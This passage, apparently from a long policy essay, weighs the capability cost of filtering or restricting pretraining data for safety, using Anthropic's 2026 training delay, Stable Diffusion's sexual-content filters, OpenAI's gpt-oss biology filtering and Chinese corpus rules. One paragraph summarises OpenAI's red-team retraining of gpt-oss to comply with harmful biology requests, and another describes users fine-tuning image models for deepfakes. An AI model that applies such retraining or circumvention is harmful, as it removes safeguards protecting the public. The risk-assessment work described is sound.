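The recruitment story is plausible evidence that companies copy safety practices that require little sacrifice, but it is not much evidence about whether they would copy more demanding ones. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, but that lead is measured in months, so giving up part of it is a much smaller sacrifice than falling years behind. Buyers of a model trained on a million books would have to value safety enough to accept capabilities that might be several years out of date.

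If the safety tax were negative, meaning that the safety measure also improved the model, developers would adopt the measure out of self-interest and competition would spread it. Synthetic text is the most promising candidate, because companies already want it to improve reasoning and could include examples of good conduct in it.

So far, the evidence that changing pretraining data for safety barely affects capability is stronger than the evidence that it improves capability. Keeping only safe documents barely changed benchmark scores in *Safety Pretraining*, and adding good examples lowered them slightly in *Alignment Pretraining*. Neither result suggests that a large model would improve if its corpus were reduced to a small approved library.

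### What Anthropic's delay cost

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily accepted a delay for safety that was large enough to compare with these estimates. Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called this "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

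Six weeks is nearly half of Raschka's 93 days. At sixfold yearly progress, it equals a compute penalty of about 1.23-fold, slightly more than the penalty from a strong topic filter when the developer doesn't replace the lost text. Anthropic has therefore shown that a leading company will accept a penalty of about that size without waiting for its rivals. The lag from a million-book corpus would be at least 20 times as long.

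The delay may have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because research continues while the large run waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. This helps explain why Anthropic could accept the delay, but it also means that the delay did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

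A restriction on how companies use new models would have a larger effect. Anthropic has agreed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei suggests that a law could require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The 60-day wait doesn't cause a longer delay because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is almost as good. Restricting pretraining to a small corpus differs from all of these measures because it would weaken every later model, including those that help with research.

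Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although other news could have moved them. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader questioned whether the company had given up anything, asking if it had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the six weeks on later training anyway.

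In the same discussion, Roger Dearnaley, who proposed training a model entirely on synthetic text, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60 percent chance with someone else in the lead, stopping alone would lower the odds of a good outcome by giving the lead to a more dangerous developer.

The same reasoning can be applied to a corpus restriction. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the restriction would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 90 percent if its developer still led. If q is the probability of keeping the lead, the restriction is worthwhile when

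0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

or when q is more than two-thirds. A topic filter would easily pass this test. A million-book corpus would fail it, since the developer would almost certainly lose the lead. A developer who thought its rivals were no more dangerous than itself would reach a different conclusion, because it would lose nothing by letting them win.

### Sharing the cost

If every developer accepted the same restriction, none would fall behind the others. In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps towards this general kind of coordination. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. The evaluators would examine training pipelines as well as finished models, so they could presumably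 check what a corpus contained.

In the race model, more information about rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine the trust needed for an agreement. Evaluators could help build trust while giving rivals less reason to race by reporting on safety practices without revealing how capable an unreleased model is.

A rule that applied only in the US would still leave American companies competing with China. Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months gives a break-even penalty of 2.4- to 6-fold, which is more than an individual company could bear but far less than the penalty for using a million-book corpus. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead, and that international coordination is therefore likely to be necessary. Amodei considers stopping or pausing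 AI development infeasible and undesirable.

Agreements between companies also carry a legal risk. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. A joint promise to train on smaller corpora could draw the same complaint, because the companies would be deliberately giving customers a weaker product.

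Huamani reports in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work could begin without one. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. The suit's claims are unproven, but companies may hesitate to agree on costly limits until a court or regulator clarifies the law.

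International agreement has not gone much further. On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose known risks, build ways of shutting down models under their control, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It sets no deadlines or numerical limits and doesn't mention training data. It acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from models, but also supports preserving the benefits of open weights.

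Accounts differ on who signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, including the UK and Japan. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not. Neither list includes Moonshot, which makes the leading Chinese open-weight models, or Amazon, which makes the leading American ones. If the signatories did agree to restrict their training data, their customers could still switch to those models.

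## What happened when developers restricted their training data

The clearest case of users turning away from a model with restricted training data is Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight model that generates images from text. Stability AI released it in November 2022 after removing sexual images from the training data. Users complained immediately, and about two weeks later the company loosened the filter. Developers of language models have also filtered out sexual or weapons-related text, but this has caused much less protest.

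### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI drew its training data from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images. A classifier gave each image a score called punsafe, which estimated the probability that the image was sexually explicit. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, the company kept only images that scored below 0.1, a threshold that Microsoft Azure's description of the model calls "conservative". The filter removed even images scoring 0.2, which had an 80 percent chance of not being explicit if the scores were accurate.

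The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the aim was to protect children. He argued that an open model could include children or sexual content but not both, because people can combine anything the model has learned, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI reported in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that version 2.0 was much better at buildings, interiors and wildlife, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users therefore had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

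Version 2.1 raised the threshold to 0.98, so the filter removed only images that the classifier was almost certain were explicit. According to the model card on Hugging Face, Stability AI trained the smaller of the two 2.0 models for another 220,000 steps with the looser filter, about 16 percent of the 1.4 million steps in the original training.

Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that converts a written prompt into numbers that guide the image. Stability AI replaced OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, which was trained on different data. Users soon found they could no longer imitate the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski by adding his name to a prompt. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* blamed the company for deleting artists' names from the image labels. Mostaque denied this and said OpenAI's data had contained more artists and celebrities.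 *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) also attributes the loss of artists and celebrities to the encoder, and it attributes the loss of sexual content to the filter.

The worse human figures probably came mostly from the filter. Stable Diffusion 2.1 kept the new encoder, and Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands after loosening the filter. But version 2.1 also had more training, which may explain some of the improvement.

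### Whether users came back

Loosening the filter did not fully restore what the original filter had removed. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on the same 1,334 prompts, many of them likely to produce unsafe pictures, and scored the results with an automated safety checker, on which higher scores mean less safe images.

| Version | Training images | Parameters in the main network | Average unsafe score |
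|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | LAION, without the filter for sexual content | 860 million | 0.175 |
| 2.1 | LAION, strict filter and then a loose one | 865 million | 0.100 |
| SDXL, from 2023 | Private collection | 2.6 billion | 0.065 |

Many users stayed with version 1.5. More than two years after the release of 2.0, version 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, where it and SDXL were the two most popular versions (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, *Deepfakes on Demand*, 2025). On Civitai, a site where hobbyists share modified image models, most of the ten most-downloaded full models derived from version 1.5 or SDXL (Wagner and Cetinic, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) used version 1.5 for its experiments partly because it was more popular than 2.0.

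Sexual content was one reason people kept using an older version of Stable Diffusion. A December 2023 report from the Stanford Internet Observatory found that this version was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to Fortune (2023). A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies it as version 1.5. Nobody could recall it, because people had copies on their own computers. But version 1.5 also had many add-ons that didn't work with 2.0, so dislike of the filter doesn't fully explain its popularity.

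SDXL became popular even though its images scored as the safest of the three. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, complained that Stability AI had filtered adult content from SDXL too and had made it worse at depicting bodies, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. However, SDXL's main network was three times as large as that of version 1.5, and people evidently thought the model was worth having. Version 2.1 was almost the same size as 1.5, so it had much less to offer to make up for what the filter had removed.

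Users could also put the missing content back. When defending version 2.0, Mostaque had said that adding content to a trained model was much easier than removing it. Hawkins and colleagues found that people could adapt an image model to depict a particular person with 20 pictures, a good consumer graphics card and about 15 minutes of training. They counted almost 35,000 public model variants for making deepfakes, with nearly 15 million downloads. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of images on Civitai rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. When they prompted the site's ten most popular models with only the word "woman", most of the results were nudes. The filters in Stability AI's own models therefore did little to limit what this community produced.

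Stability AI had similar trouble with Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024. The company again filtered explicit images, and users again complained about mangled hands and bodies. Many blamed the filter, but 404 Media could not confirm this. Civitai temporarily banned the model because of a separate dispute over its new licence. In July, Stability AI conceded in its *License Update* that the model "didn't meet our community's high expectations". A month later, Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open model whose most popular version had more than a million monthly downloads by early 2025.

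### What language-model developers filter out

OpenAI has removed some weapons-related text from its training data since at least GPT-4o. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes using classifiers to filter out child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI considered this only an extra layer of defence and wrote that most of its effective safety measures came after pretraining, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context.

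Filtering pretraining data matters more for open-weight models, because users can remove safety training added later. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered out certain weapons-related data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's weapons filters and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

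They looked for the effect of that halving by comparing the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests but hadn't had its biology data cut in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals, so that unwillingness to answer would not look like ignorance. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but its scores were roughly in line with its general ability.

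The restriction therefore caused no measurable loss of capability and no measurable gain in safety. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the dataset, because Wallace and colleagues do not report that o4-mini was trained without the weapons filters. Halving is also a very mild restriction, since the remaining half probably contains many of the same facts. The topic filters in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly all the relevant documents, had a much larger effect on the models' knowledge of those topics.

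OpenAI also tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone with a large budget retrained it. Its researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better. The released model scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but the retrained model beat the human experts. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI decided to release the model partly because of these results and partly because it found that other open-weight models were already nearly as capable on most of the tests.

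Google describes a broader filter, but in less detail. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for its open-weight Gemma 3 models. The filtering was meant to make harmful output less likely, and Google's policies on such output cover hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The description includes no estimate of the filtering's effect on capability.

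Safety filtering doesn't always remove weapons knowledge, as in the case of Beam, a model the American company Reflection AI released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information. Reflection AI plans to use filters for specific harms in future models. The remaining corpus was still very large, with 13.7 trillion unique tokens, or 23.8 trillion counting repeats.

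Reflection AI does not report how its safety filter affected capability, though it had a good way to measure this. It tested changes to its training recipe on a series of small models and compared the compute it used with what the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, much as Rathi and Radford did for their filters. It could not distinguish differences of less than about 5 percent from noise. According to the estimate used earlier for *Deep Ignorance*, a topic filter should reduce effective compute by about 2 percent if the developer repeats the remaining text to replace what was removed. Reflection's test could not detect a reduction that small, which may be one reason developers rarely report one.

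Crude quality rules can discard far more useful text than a safety filter. Reflection AI tested a common set of web-cleaning rules on the science, code and mathematics pages it had selected. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each group, or 1.8 trillion in total. Like Stability AI's first filter, they would have thrown out good material because it superficially resembled bad material. Reflection AI instead sorted pages by subject and designed separate filters for each subject.

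Developers' public descriptions don't always show whether a restriction is still in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to rigorous filtering for quality and "potential risks". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only personal information in its description of training data filtering. OpenAI may well still remove weapons-related text, but the card doesn't show whether it does. The card attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to changes in the composition of the pretraining data, so OpenAI still uses pretraining data for safety, though it doesn't explain what it changed.

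### Meta's decision not to filter toxic text

Meta wrote in its 2023 paper on Llama 2 that it had deliberately left toxic text in the corpus so that the model would be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. It also worried that aggressive filtering would remove text about some demographic groups, and it expected that a model familiar with toxic text would need fewer examples during safety training. Meta estimated that only about 0.2 percent of the documents were likely to be toxic, so a filter would have removed little text.

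The later experiments with toxicity filters and 4chan posts partly support Meta's reasoning, but Meta soon dropped the policy. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes removing websites that Meta had ranked as harmful or that were known for adult content. Filtering whole websites is less precise than judging each document, but it takes little compute and leaves plenty of rude text on ordinary sites for a model to learn from.

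### The phi models as a commercial test

Microsoft's phi models are the best commercial test of small curated corpora, although Microsoft selected the text for quality rather than safety. It brought back web text as the models grew. The table draws on Microsoft's papers and model descriptions.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens, counting repeats | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
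| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | About 50 billion | Filtered code, synthetic textbooks |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | Synthetic textbooks, filtered code |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | Synthetic text, filtered web pages |
| phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | Heavily filtered web pages, synthetic text |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | Synthetic text, web pages and rewrites, code, books |

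The amount of training grew about 200-fold in 18 months. The number of unique tokens rose from about 250 billion for phi-2, which a very large library could still hold, to 3.3 trillion for phi-4. Filtered web pages and rewrites of them supplied 30 percent of phi-4's training tokens.

Microsoft continued to select its text strictly. Its phi-3 paper says, for example, that the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day might be good training data for a frontier model, but should be left out for a small one to leave more room for reasoning. Microsoft acknowledges in the paper that phi-3-mini knows relatively few facts and suggests giving it a search engine. This strategy makes sense for a model with 4 billion parameters, but a much larger one has plenty of room for such facts.

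The phi models were mainly used commercially where a small model is an advantage. Microsoft built a version called Phi Silica into Windows computers with AI chips, where it can summarise and rewrite text without sending it to a data centre. In 2025 the company also made phi-4-mini available to websites through its Edge browser. For its main Copilot assistant, which handles much harder requests, Microsoft relied on OpenAI's large models. Customers will therefore use a model trained on carefully selected text when it is cheap, private and good enough for the task, but they didn't have to give up a more capable model to do so, because Microsoft offered both.

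### Rules and proposals on training data

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes filtering and cleaning training data as one example of an appropriate safety measure. Developers who sign the code can rely on other measures instead. The example appears in the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also leaves the choice of safeguards to large developers, but requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

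In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers of public AI services not to train on any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96 percent must pass. The document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

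The Chinese rules show that a government can limit training corpora without preventing developers from building strong models, since the leading open-weight models are Chinese. But the limits are loose. A 96 percent pass rate could leave 400 million bad documents in a corpus of 10 billion, while the audit Young proposes would allow about three million. The rules also were not designed mainly to keep weapons knowledge out of models, and much of the content they restrict is politically sensitive.

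Another approach is to control dangerous data before developers can collect it. In February 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that biological data should have security levels, as laboratories do. Most data would stay open, but scientists would need approval to use the small part that could help a model learn, for example, what makes a virus spread more easily. This would make it harder to restore what a filter removes from a biological model, though it would work much better for new data than for data already downloaded.

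### Why some restrictions lasted

Stability AI's first filter removed something many users wanted and also damaged the model's ability to draw people, which almost all of them wanted. Anyone could see the damage within a few minutes. By contrast, most chatbot users would never notice a filter on weapons data, and the few researchers it inconveniences may not realise that it caused a poor answer.

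The filter's precision mattered as well as its subject. Version 2.1 still excluded the most explicit images, but its looser threshold removed fewer ordinary pictures of people, and users complained much less. A developer who admits only approved text has much less room for this kind of compromise between safety and capability, because the corpus excludes nearly all harmless text from the start.

Users could also choose version 1.5 instead, which was free, ran on the same computers and was nearly the same size as the restricted model. People accepted SDXL, despite its cleaner output, because it was better in other ways. Users might likewise accept a noticeable restriction from a language-model developer with a large lead, but a model trained on a small corpus would probably be worse than its rivals at most things, with no such improvement to offset the loss.

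A filter may stay in use without being effective. OpenAI's reduction in biology data caused no visible loss of capability, perhaps because it removed so little knowledge. Both OpenAI and Reflection AI also judged their open-weight models partly by how much danger they added beyond that of models already available. By that standard, the more capable the existing unrestricted models are, the less any one developer gains by filtering. Developers have so far kept the restrictions that their customers barely notice, and they face the least pressure to check whether those restrictions work.
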